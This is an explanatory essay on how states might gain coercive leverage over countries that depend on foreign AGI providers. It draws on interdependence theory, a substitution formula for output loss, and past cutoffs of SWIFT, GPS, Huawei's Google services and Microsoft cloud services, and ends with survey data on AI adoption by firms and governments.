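# How leverage from dependence on AGI would differ from earlier technology cutoffs

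## How a cutoff gives a supplier leverage

Many states rely on foreign companies for services such as payment messaging, satellite navigation, phone software and cloud computing. The government with legal authority over such a company can order it to stop serving a country, or threaten to do so unless that country gives something up. Economists and political scientists have studied such threats since the 1940s, mostly in trade, oil and finance. Dependence on very capable AI is newer, and it is an open question whether it would expose a state to more pressure than the older kinds of dependence did.

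Suppose the tax ministry of a mid-sized country has handed most of its casework to a foreign AI system, which reads the returns, picks the audits, drafts the letters and maintains the ministry's software. Many of the officials who used to do this work have retired, and the ministry did not replace them. The government of the system's home country then tells the finance minister that access will end in four days unless parliament drops a planned tax on foreign technology firms. Sudden withdrawal, at least, has a precedent. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost two leading American models without warning in June 2026, after a US export-control order.

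The system in the ministry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most paid mental work at least as well as people do. The provider is the company or project that runs a model and sells or grants access to it. A cutoff is a deliberate withdrawal or worsening of the service by the provider or the state that governs it. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening a loss that the other side cannot easily avoid.

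How easily the minister can avoid the loss depends partly on where the model runs. Users of a closed model send each request to the provider's machines, so the provider can end the service by refusing the next request. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and run the model on their own computers.

### Who can close a chokepoint

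*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the usual starting point for this subject, and it begins with the shape of economic networks. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers connect to one another through intermediaries. Over time a few intermediaries end up with most of the connections, because new members prefer to join where others already are and large operators have lower costs. A challenger with a better product still has to persuade many users to move at the same time. SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, had about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted faster messages than telex and had no plan to build a tool of foreign policy.

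A state with authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one watcher can observe everyone. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a point in a network that many depend on and one state can close. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

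Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs two things to gain this advantage: physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic institutions that can turn that jurisdiction into orders. Their two cases differ on the second requirement, although the United States had as large a market and as strong an army in both. In payment messaging, the United States and its allies could both extract information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, American agencies could require companies to hand over data, but the country had no institutions for requiring them to exclude another state.

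Legal authority matters because it overrides the provider's wishes. If a government forbids a company to sell to a foreign ministry, the ministry loses the service even if the company wants to keep it as a customer and has signed a contract to do so. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the allied users in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. A government without authority over the provider can only ask it to cut off service. Even legal authority has limits, since nobody can retract access to an open model after its release (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, *Technological Chokepoints*, 2026).

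An AI provider fits the network account only in part. Economies of scale favour a few big providers, as they favour a few big payment systems. But a bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, and a bank that wants to leave has to bring its partners along. A tax ministry's AI processes returns just as well if a neighbouring country's ministry uses a different one. A country could therefore change AI providers on its own if another provider sold it a comparable model. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. For most states, then, the danger seems closer to relying on another country for something nobody else can supply than to being expelled from a network. That is an older problem, which Farrell and Newman deliberately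 distinguish from the one they study.

### Loss before and after adapting

The classic treatment of that older problem is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written soon after Germany had used trade to press its smaller neighbours. Hirschman observed that a country would lose its gains from trade if the trade stopped, so gain from trade and dependence on trade are "merely two aspects of the same phenomenon" (quoted in Baldwin 1980, *Interdependence and power*). By the same reasoning, the more a tax ministry saves by using AGI, the more it would lose if the supplier cut off access.

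However, Baldwin notes in a footnote that a country that grows rich through trade depends on trade, but not necessarily on any one partner. Similarly, a single AI provider can take away only the difference between its service and the next best one the ministry could use. If three providers in three countries sell equally good models, the ministry may depend heavily on AGI but hardly at all on any one of them.

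Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, divide the loss into two parts. Sensitivity is the loss an outside change causes before a country has altered its policies, and vulnerability is the loss that remains after it has altered them. In their example, two countries each import 35 percent of the petroleum they need, so they are about equally sensitive to a price rise. Only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, so the other is more vulnerable.

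The country hurt most at first can even end up hurt least. Keohane and Nye graph three countries facing the same shock, and the one with the highest initial costs reduces them almost to nothing by the third period because it finds a policy that works. A supplier who looked only at the first weeks would pick the wrong target. Their monetary example is similar. In the late 1960s, speculators could hurt both Britain and the United States by selling their currencies, but the United States could change the rules of the system with consequences it thought tolerable, and it did so in August 1971.

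Baldwin objects that only the second idea should be called dependence. In ordinary English, and in most writing on world affairs, to depend on someone has meant that one would lose a lot by breaking off the relationship; he finds this usage in a seventeenth-century complaint about depending on foreign countries for hemp. He also notes that Kenneth Waltz had drawn the distinction by 1970. He is probably right about the word, but the early loss still matters when judging a threat. Friday's deadline gives the minister no time to retrain officials, and if the demand concerns a vote next week, the supplier may not care what the ministry can rebuild by next year.

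### Weighing the loss against the demand

The size of the loss and the time until replacement can be combined by multiplying the annual loss by the number of years it lasts. A cutoff that lowers output by 10% for two years and one that lowers it by 2% for ten years both add up to a loss of a fifth of one year's output. If the loss shrinks as people adapt, the yearly figures are added together, so losses of 10% in the first year, 4% in the second and 1% in the third total 15% of one year's output. Keohane and Nye similarly treat a country's total sensitivity as the area under a line of costs over time.

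They add that later losses should count for less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, with each year's loss falling at the end of the year, losing 10% of annual output for two years comes to about 18.6% of a year's output, and losing 2% for ten years comes to about 15.4%. The gap is small next to the uncertainty in everything else, so simply multiplying the annual loss by the number of years is good enough for comparing cases. A worse defect of this method is that it treats a short, sharp loss and a long, mild one as the same, which a government at war or a month from an election would not do.

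The threat works if the target expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines a dominant state's power over a target as the difference between how well off the target would be if relations continued undisturbed and how well off it would be if the threat were carried out. The target would never give up more than that, because it would then do better to refuse. It may also doubt that the supplier will act, so it should compare the concession with its expected loss from refusing. Suppose a cutoff would cost the minister's country a fifth of a year's output, and the minister thinks a refusal has a one in four chance of leading to one. The expected loss is 5% of a year's output, so a concession that costs less than that is worth making.

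A threat to cut off supply is worth making at least once, but the supplier can make the same threat again next year. Clayton and colleagues show that repetition weakens threats of punishment, because a target that refuses and takes the loss also escapes later demands, while a target that complies can expect more of them. The supplier can also threaten companies rather than their government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same three economists, finds that this gives the supplier an advantage, because a private firm takes less account than its government would of how its compliance affects the rest of the economy.

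A supplier's threat is credible if the supplier can bear the consequences of carrying it out, which include lost sales and possibly retaliation. Farrell (2025), in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, gives the example of rare earths, where China's hold on the market led Washington to scale back its own threats. But a supplier with many customers has a reason to accept some loss, because if it fails to carry out a threat against one customer, its later threats will persuade fewer of the others. A supplier can also combine threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), also by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, attributes much of the power of large states to joint threats, in which defying one demand means losing access to several things at once, such as dollar payments and semiconductors.

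### A formula for the annual loss

The number of years is something one can estimate from experience with other systems. The annual loss is harder, and here economists have a standard formula. It treats output as a mixture of inputs that can partly stand in for one another:

output lost = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

s is the share of spending that goes to the input before the cutoff. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs replace this one, and it must be above 1. If the input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the others, users cut their use of it relative to the others by σ percent.

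The formula assumes that after the cutoff the user has the same budget and spends it all on the remaining inputs. These do the job less well, so each unit of output costs more and the budget buys fewer units. Three cases show how much the loss of output depends on σ.

| Share of spending lost (s) | Ease of replacement (σ) | Rise in cost per unit of output | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 11% | 10% |
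| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 19% | 16% |

In the last row, 1 − s is 0.5 and the exponent is 1/(5 − 1), or 0.25. Raising 0.5 to the power 0.25 gives 0.84, so output falls by 16%. A country that spends half its budget on an input with good substitutes loses only a little more output than one that spends a tenth on an input with mediocre substitutes.

The loss rises steeply as σ falls towards 1, even when the share cut off is small. With a tenth of spending cut off, the loss is 19% if σ is 1.5 and 65% if σ is 1.1. The formula no longer applies when σ is 1 or below, because the inputs are then complements, meaning they are useful only together. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, losing any one of them stops all production. Real organisations improvise and seldom stop completely, so a result of zero output is best read as a large loss whose size the formula can't measure.

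Clayton and colleagues derive the formula for a small open economy, and several assumptions come with it:

- The country is too small to affect world prices, so the remaining inputs cost what they did before.
- Trade balances. The country cannot borrow or run down savings to soften the blow.
- Adjustment takes no time. The formula compares the position before the cutoff with the position after users have rearranged their spending, and it leaves out the chaos of the first weeks.
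- The elasticity is the same for the first task that loses the input and for the last.
- Output rises in proportion to inputs. The original has a further term, β, for returns to scale, and the version above sets it to 1. At 0.5 the loss in the second row would be 29% instead of 50%.

The assumption about time matters most for AI, and letting σ rise over time roughly corrects it. In the first week, the tax ministry has almost nothing to put in the system's place, so σ is close to 1. A year later it may have another provider, an open-weight model or rehired staff, and a σ of 2 or 5 might be more accurate. If AGI takes a tenth of the ministry's spending, the annual rate of loss falls from about 65% to 10% or 3%. The same formula then gives both sensitivity, at the low σ, and vulnerability, at the higher one. Any value of σ for AGI is a guess, and it will differ between tasks.

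For technology, Clayton and colleagues also give a two-layer version that separates dependence on the technology from dependence on the supplier. Suppose a country spends a tenth of its budget on AI, a coalition of states controls 95% of that AI, σ between suppliers is 2, and β is again 1. A cutoff then reduces output by 26%. The loss is 17% if the coalition controls 85%, and 7% if it controls 50%. The first few percentage points of diversification reduce the loss most. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by the same authors, makes this its main practical advice, because power rises disproportionately as a supplier nears full control, so even a minor alternative can remove a good part of it. The advice assumes that the alternative can grow when everybody turns to it at once. For AI, that requires spare computing power, which may be scarce.

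### Four questions to put to any dependence

Sim and colleagues judge a country's exposure to a technology by how concentrated the supply is, how easily something else can replace it, how much it costs to switch, and how long replacement takes. Most of these factors are covered by four questions that apply equally to payment systems and AGI.

- How deep is the dependence? Depth is how much stops or worsens when the service goes, before anyone has adapted. The tax ministry's spending on AI is a poor guide to it if refunds, audits and software repairs all stop together.
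- How long does it take to switch? This sets the number of years in the measure. A new contract may take days and the testing, retraining and rebuilding around it much longer.
- What is the fallback? An older model, an open-weight model or human workers may do part of the job in the meantime, and the part they cannot do is the annual loss.
- How visible is the cutoff? A minister who receives an ultimatum knows what is at stake and can start looking for another supplier on Monday afternoon. If the provider instead makes the service quietly worse, the ministry may go on relying on it, and the loss runs for as long as nobody notices. The supplier pays for the secrecy, since it cannot bargain with a harm it will not admit to.

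## What happened when payments, navigation, phone software and cloud services were cut

Governments have cut off foreign services often enough since 2012 to partly answer these four questions. The evidence is best for payment messaging, because Iran and Russia both lost access to it and economists have obtained bank and customs data on the Russian case. There is less evidence on navigation, phones and cloud services, and one of the best-known stories, about India and GPS, is probably wrong as usually told.

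### What SWIFT carries

SWIFT carries messages about money, but it holds no accounts and settles no payments (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a customer in Azerbaijan owes dollars to a fertiliser producer in Belarus. The customer's bank keeps a dollar account with JPMorgan Chase, and the producer's bank keeps one with Citibank. JPMorgan takes the sum out of the first account, Citibank adds it to the second, and the two American banks settle with each other at the Federal Reserve. SWIFT carries the instructions between the banks in a standard format that their computers can read.

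A government can break this chain in more than one place. If it has the Belarusian bank removed from SWIFT, the bank still has its dollar account but must send its instructions another way, such as by secure fax. If it freezes the account or forbids Citibank to deal with the bank, another messaging system won't help. Sanctioned countries have usually faced both kinds of sanction at about the same time, along with restrictions on oil or other goods, so a fall in trade after a SWIFT ban is a poor measure of the ban's effect.

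### Iran in 2012 and 2018

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, so the European Union can give it orders but the United States cannot. It has refused political requests not backed by EU law, including a campaign that began in 2004 to remove banks owned by Burma's military rulers. In early 2012 a bill in the US Congress proposed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iran's central bank and other listed banks. *International Financial Messaging Systems* (Wong and Nelson, 2021) reports that on 17 February SWIFT said it was ready to disconnect them once the EU made its position clear. The EU did so on 15 March, and SWIFT announced the same day that it would stop serving the Iranian banks under European sanctions (Swift, 2012). They lost access two days later and regained it in February 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 deal.

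The second disconnection happened without an EU order. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 while the EU stayed in, and Washington gave SWIFT six months to remove the Iranian banks or face sanctions. SWIFT removed them that November and called the step regrettable. This case fits poorly with Farrell and Newman's account, in which a state needs jurisdiction over the hub, because Washington had none over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. The threat worked because SWIFT's members could not do without the dollar system, which was under US jurisdiction. European banks had helped found SWIFT in 1973 partly because they feared an American monopoly over financial messages.

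The effect of cutting Iran off from SWIFT in 2012 is hard to isolate because, in the same year, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and froze the assets of Iran's central bank. UFM Market Trends' *The Sanction Putin Fears the Most* reports that Iran's exports fell by 28% and its GDP by 7.5% that year, and people often attribute figures like these to the loss of SWIFT. INSM (2026), a German free-market lobby group, also finds that Western sanctions sharply reduced Iran's integration in world trade, especially after 2012, but this is the combined effect of all the sanctions. Dubowitz (2018), in *SWIFT Sanctions*, describes the disconnection as widely seen as one of the most powerful measures of the period, but this is an opinion rather than an estimate, and he works for a Washington group that lobbied for a hard line on Iran. The effect of the 2018 cutoff is no easier to isolate, since American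 oil and banking sanctions returned with it.

Payments inside Iran kept working because the country ran its own card network, Shaparak, which American Banker's *Inside Iran's payments system* describes as a product of Iran's isolation. Iranian manufacturers replaced European parts with Chinese ones or bought European parts that traders re-exported from Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Industrial productivity held steady while direct European exports to Iran fell. International payments remained a problem. According to the Washington Institute, Iran's workarounds were expensive and cumbersome, and it had great difficulty paying for Russian wheat even though American sanctions did not cover wheat.

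Friendly governments did little better at building a replacement. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a clearing house called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without SWIFT. Wong and Nelson report that by July 2021 it had handled one transaction, a shipment of medical goods. Russia had a motive to help and a messaging system of its own. But Iranian state television did not show an Iranian bank card withdrawing cash from a Russian machine until November 2024, six years after the second disconnection, according to FDD's *Iran, Russia Link Banking Systems in Effort to Bypass Western Sanctions* (2024).

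### Russian banks from March 2022

The EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT on 12 March 2022, just over two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It removed three more on 14 June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Gazprombank and many others stayed connected, reportedly in part because European countries had to keep paying for Russian gas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*. *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, by Jiao and Wei, reports that the ten excluded banks handled about a third of Russia's exports by value and a quarter of its imports in 2016.

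Euro payments into and out of the Russian banks excluded from SWIFT fell by 99.9%, according to *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024). The paper uses daily records from TARGET2, the system through which European banks settled large euro payments, to compare sanctioned Russian banks with unsanctioned ones. It estimates separately the effects of exclusion from SWIFT, a freeze on funds, and a ban on raising money in European capital markets, and finds that exclusion had the largest effect. Payments had already fallen by about 99% in the few days between the announcement of the exclusion and the date it took effect, so the banks had very little time to rearrange their business.

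Trade fell much less than payments. Jiao and Wei used Russian customs records for 2016 and 2017, which name the bank behind most transactions, to identify each firm's main bank for its trade with each country. They then followed those firms' trade from 2020 to the end of 2023. They mainly compare firms with different banks that trade the same product with the same country in the same month. A Western export ban on that product affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. The table shows the change in trade that they attribute to each event.

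| Firm's main bank | Imports from the West | Imports from elsewhere | Exports to the West | Exports to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from SWIFT in March 2022 | −24% | −8% | −19% | 0% |
| Removed from SWIFT in June 2022 | −37% | +6% | −17% | −7% |
| Western-owned | −49% | −27% | −23% | −13% |

Across all countries, the March removals cut affected firms' imports by 16% and their exports by about 5%. The June removals cut imports by 17% and exports by 9%. Most of the decline came from firms that stopped trading altogether. Nearly 90% of firms used only one bank for their trade with a given country, and more than 90% still had the same main bank a year later, so many probably had no second bank to use.

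Many large Western banks announced in March 2022 that they would leave Russia, generally without any order from their governments. Surprisingly, their customers lost more trade than the customers of banks that the EU had removed from SWIFT (last row of the table). Jiao and Wei's estimates for individual trading partners add up to about $26 billion a year in lost imports from the two SWIFT rounds and about $40 billion from the retreat of Western banks. These totals are rough because some of the underlying estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

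Another way to separate the banking measures from the trade measures is to leave out every product under Western export controls. The effect of the March removals on imports then drops from 16% to about 9%, while the effect of the June removals hardly changes. Part of the apparent damage from the March removals seems to have depended on the combination of banking and trade sanctions.

These figures could overstate or understate Russia's loss. If a rival with a connected bank took over an importer's customers, the country lost less than the comparison suggests. But the country may have lost more, because the comparison is with firms whose banks were treated as unaffected, and those banks had trouble too. Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, studied the accounts that banks hold with one another and found that in heavily sanctioned countries, banks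 under no sanctions also lost Western connections. Foreign banks apparently avoided the whole country because they feared future sanctions or the cost of checking every payment.

The same study found that among sanctioned banks in all countries that still reported any foreign correspondent, the share with one for dollars fell from 87% to 28%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. Those that kept some dollar access needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. Each extra step adds a fee, a delay and another institution that may refuse the payment. These figures cover bank sanctions generally, including freezes and bans on dealing as well as removal from SWIFT.

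Russia had eight years of warning that it might lose access to SWIFT. The European Parliament called for Russia's removal in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and the Russian central bank built its own messaging system, SPFS, that same year. But in 2021 SPFS carried only about a fifth of domestic Russian transfers, and Cipriani and colleagues describe its reach abroad as limited. China's system, CIPS, had 1,280 participants in 103 countries by January 2022, but its payment volume was about 0.3% of SWIFT's, and most of its transactions still used SWIFT messages.

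Switching currencies and trading partners helped Russia more. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1% to 16% during 2022, and the rouble's from 12% to 34%, according to Re: Russia. China supplied about 20% of Russia's imports in 2019 and about 50% in 2023. Jiao and Wei find that trade in yuan and other non-Western currencies weakened the effect of the financial sanctions, while barter made no significant difference. The losses faded within months for imports from outside the West but persisted for imports from the West.

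High oil prices made the loss of SWIFT look less harmful to Russia than it was. Russian export revenue stayed high after March 2022, and some observers took that as proof that the workarounds had succeeded. Researchers writing for interest.co.nz examined monthly data up to February 2024 and attributed much of that strength to the worldwide rise in oil prices and little of it to SPFS. Iran's loss of SWIFT looks worse than it was because Iran was also under an oil embargo.

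### Satellite navigation and the Kargil story

The United States runs GPS, and through most of the 1990s it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, the operators added a constantly changing error to the transmission time given in the satellites' messages, according to Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability*. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 100 billionths shifts the apparent distance to the satellite by about 30 metres. American forces and approved allies had receivers that could remove the error.

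President Clinton ended Selective Availability just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) confirms that the change took effect on all the satellites at once. At a reference station in Kentucky, 95% of readings fell within 45.0 metres of the true position before the change and within 6.3 metres after it, according to *Data From the First Week*. In 2007 the government made the decision permanent by choosing to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the official account, *Selective Availability*.

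The US government had announced the error it added to GPS, so users could plan for it, unlike buyers of rigged cipher machines. A ground station at a known location could compare its true position with the one GPS gave and broadcast the difference, which nearby receivers used to correct their own positions. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, even though another part of the government had added the error. Ships near the coast therefore lost little accuracy, while users out of range of a correction signal lost more.

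During the Kargil war of 1999, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line of control in Kashmir. Indian newspapers have often repeated the claim that New Delhi asked Washington for GPS data on the area and was refused. This makes little sense if it refers to the civilian service, because GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them and anyone with a receiver can use the signal without permission. Indian troops with ordinary receivers would have had the same signal as everyone else, with the same error. To deny it over Kargil alone, the United States would have had to jam it locally or alter the satellites as they passed, and altering the satellites would also have affected Pakistan, western China and airliners over the region. A year later, American officials said the military was still working on ways to deny GPS to a single region.

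Washington could certainly have refused India access to the encrypted military GPS signal, and India had reason to ask for it, because an error of 45 metres matters to a gunner aiming at a ridge. Such a refusal is plausible, though no official record of the request appears to be public. But it would have denied India something it had never had, so Kargil is weak evidence about what happens when a state loses a service it already relies on.

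No country has gone through a deliberate nationwide GPS shutdown either, so the cost of one can only be estimated. In a 2019 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research institute RTI International estimated that a 30-day outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and more during the spring planting season. A 2023 study by the consultancy London Economics for the British government estimated that seven days without any satellite navigation would cost about £7.6 billion. The daily cost is around 2% of a day's GDP in the American study and around 15% in the British one. The difference probably comes from what the studies counted rather than from Britain being seven times as dependent, since the British total puts a price on things such as drivers' time and slower ambulances, which GDP leaves out.

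Russia, China and the European Union now run their own global satellite navigation systems, and India and Japan run regional ones. Many ordinary phones use several systems at once.

### Huawei after May 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that American firms needed a licence to supply it. Huawei was then the world's second-largest smartphone maker. Its phones ran Android, and it could still use the core of that system because the code is open-source. But its new models, starting with the Mate 30 in September 2019, came without Google's own apps and services, including the Play Store, Maps, Gmail, YouTube and the background services that many other apps need to work. Phones already on sale kept them under temporary licences.

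Google's services were already unavailable in mainland China, so Chinese buyers of a new Huawei phone lost nothing, while buyers in Spain or Malaysia lost most of what they used. Within a month of the listing, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, confirmed that the company's phone sales abroad had fallen by about 40%. In China, the research firm Canalys estimated that Huawei's shipments in the third quarter of 2019 were 66% higher than a year earlier, probably in part because of patriotic buying. By the second quarter of 2020, Huawei was briefly the world's largest phone maker, with more than 70% of its shipments going to China, although the pandemic had by then hit its rivals' markets harder than its own.

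Huawei's annual reports list revenue from phones and other consumer products of 467 billion yuan in 2019 and 483 billion in 2020, so the loss of Google did not shrink the business as a whole. Revenue halved to 243 billion in 2021. By then a second American rule, in force from September 2020, had stopped foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei if they used American technology, and Huawei had sold its cheaper brand, Honor. It is therefore a mistake to blame the whole collapse on Google's withdrawal, just as it is a mistake to blame Iran's recession on SWIFT.

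Huawei presented its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, within three months of the listing. The first phones with it came in June 2021 and could still run Android apps. A version without Android code arrived in October 2024, more than five years after the listing. Persuading thousands of developers to rebuild their apps for the system was probably harder than writing it. Huawei could do so in China, where it had hundreds of millions of users, but few developers had a reason to rebuild their apps for users elsewhere.

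Huawei's recovery, like its decline, differed by region. The company released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in August 2023 and led the Chinese market again in early 2024, according to Canalys. Its consumer revenue reached 339 billion yuan in 2024, still 30% below 2020. It has never regained its old position in Europe.

### Microsoft, Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

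*Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) lists cloud platforms, subsea cables and data centres among the world's digital chokepoints. Two disputes in 2025, both involving Microsoft, showed how a cloud service can come to be cut off.

Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft, runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later its staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara complained that Microsoft was withholding data and software that Nayara had paid for. It said Microsoft was acting on its own reading of European rules, and that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and took the matter to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July and said it was committed to its customers in India and was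 discussing continuity of service with the EU.

The interruption lasted about a week, and the refinery did not need Outlook to operate. Nayara had more serious trouble that month because shipowners and traders were avoiding it over the same sanctions. Microsoft, an American company, had interrupted an Indian firm's service because of a European measure, so India's good relations with Washington did not protect Nayara. Nayara got its service back by suing in India, where Microsoft has a large business.

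The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's staff in February 2025 over its arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, and the prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person listed. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if the court kept its contract and only Khan lost his account, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect him.

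Khan could replace a mailbox in a day, but the incident was a warning to the court. In the autumn of 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Microsoft had meanwhile promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Neither dispute involved a large-scale loss of cloud computing, in which a ministry's databases and programs all stop working at once, and there is no good example of such a loss on record.

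### Losses, replacements and political results

The table compares what the targets lost first, what fallbacks they had and how long replacement took. It leaves out visibility because the targets knew about each measure immediately.

| Case | First loss | Fallback | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012 and 2018 | Bank messages abroad | Domestic card network, Chinese goods, middlemen | Still partial six years after the second cutoff |
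| Russia, 2022 | Nearly all euro payments of excluded banks | Connected banks, yuan and roubles | Months for non-Western imports; Western imports still down at the end of 2023 |
| GPS users before 2000 | Accuracy | Ground-based corrections | Short where a correction service existed |
| Huawei, 2019 | Google services on new phones | Open-source Android, its own app store | Two years to the first HarmonyOS phones, five to drop Android code |
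| Nayara, 2025 | Email and Teams | Indian email provider | Days |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | One email account | Swiss email provider | Days |

Measured by annual loss times duration, the long cases did far more harm than the short ones. Few targets stopped functioning, but switching to a replacement left most of them with higher fees, worse service or lost markets for years. How long the switch took depended less on building the substitute than on getting others to use it. Russia had its SPFS payment messaging system and Huawei had its HarmonyOS operating system well before either could use them to do business abroad. Email was easy to replace because Rediff users can still exchange messages with Outlook users.

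Companies also went further than the law required. Western banks left Russia without being ordered to, SWIFT removed the Iranian banks in 2018 without an EU instruction, and Microsoft suspended services to Nayara based on what Nayara called Microsoft's own interpretation of EU sanctions. A government that orders a narrow cutoff may therefore get a broader one and have trouble reversing it.

The political results are mixed. Iran's first disconnection from SWIFT is the best evidence of success, because Iran negotiated, accepted limits on its nuclear programme and got its banks reconnected. But the oil embargo also put pressure on Iran, and nobody has worked out how much the disconnection contributed. After the second disconnection, Iran began in 2019 to exceed the limits it had accepted. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine three years after its banks lost access. Huawei survived and became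 less dependent on American suppliers. The International Criminal Court's warrant still stood at the end of 2025.

A difference between Iran's two disconnections may partly explain this. In 2015, the other side could offer reconnection in exchange for a specific concession, and Iran had never had the service restored and then cut again. After that happened in 2018, a promise to restore the service was worth less to Iran.

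## How much of government and the economy would depend on AGI

Nayara's refinery kept running without Outlook, and Russia kept importing after its largest banks lost access to SWIFT. Losing AGI might disrupt a ministry more, because the ministry would lose a system that did part of its work as well as one that connected it to the outside world. The amount of work that stopped on the first day would depend mostly on what job the AI had been doing.

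### Three roles for AI

Dependence is shallowest when AI is a tool that workers can stop using. British officials use Parlex, a research assistant that finds and analyses what members of parliament have said in debates, questions and committees, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). If Parlex stopped tomorrow, officials would search the parliamentary record themselves, and ministers would get later or less detailed briefings.

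AI can also do part of the work in a process, with other people waiting for its output. Iceland's Askur chatbot answers questions on the government's central web portal, and the OECD reports that it handles 90% of correspondence from citizens. If human staff handle the other 10%, losing Askur would leave them with ten times as many messages. The staff would know how to answer these messages, but there would be far too few staff to keep up.

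Dependence is deepest where AI makes routine decisions that no employee has time to make. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, comes close to this. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for certain treatments in six states before paying for them, and it hired private companies that use AI to review the requests. Traditional Medicare had rarely required such approval, so it had no large office of reviewers who could take over. A clinician must still confirm each refusal, so the AI doesn't make every decision alone. But if the software stopped working, Medicare would have to pay without checking, keep patients waiting or recruit reviewers.

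AI can play all three roles in the tax ministry from the earlier example. It is a tool when an official asks it to summarise a court ruling. It is a step in the process when it reads every return before an official signs it off. It makes the decisions once it picks the audits by itself and the office that used to pick them has closed.

Governments are moving towards giving AI deeper roles. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from systems that answer questions to systems that act, where a person sets the goal and the limits but doesn't direct each step.

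### How many firms and governments use AI

About a quarter of American employers use AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates responses to the US Census Bureau's surveys of businesses. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It was 25.0% at the start of November, but by then the Bureau had changed its question to ask about "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

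AI use also differs by industry. In early May, it was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The table compares the American figure with others. The European figures come from Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The last row comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses spending records from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who are unlikely to be typical.

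| Who was counted | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US employers of any size | Late October 2026 | 25% |
| EU firms with at least 10 staff | 2025 | 20% |
| German firms with at least 10 staff | 2026 | 37% |
| Finnish firms | Spring 2026 | 55% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Early 2026 | 69% |
| US firms that use Ramp | September 2026 | More than half |

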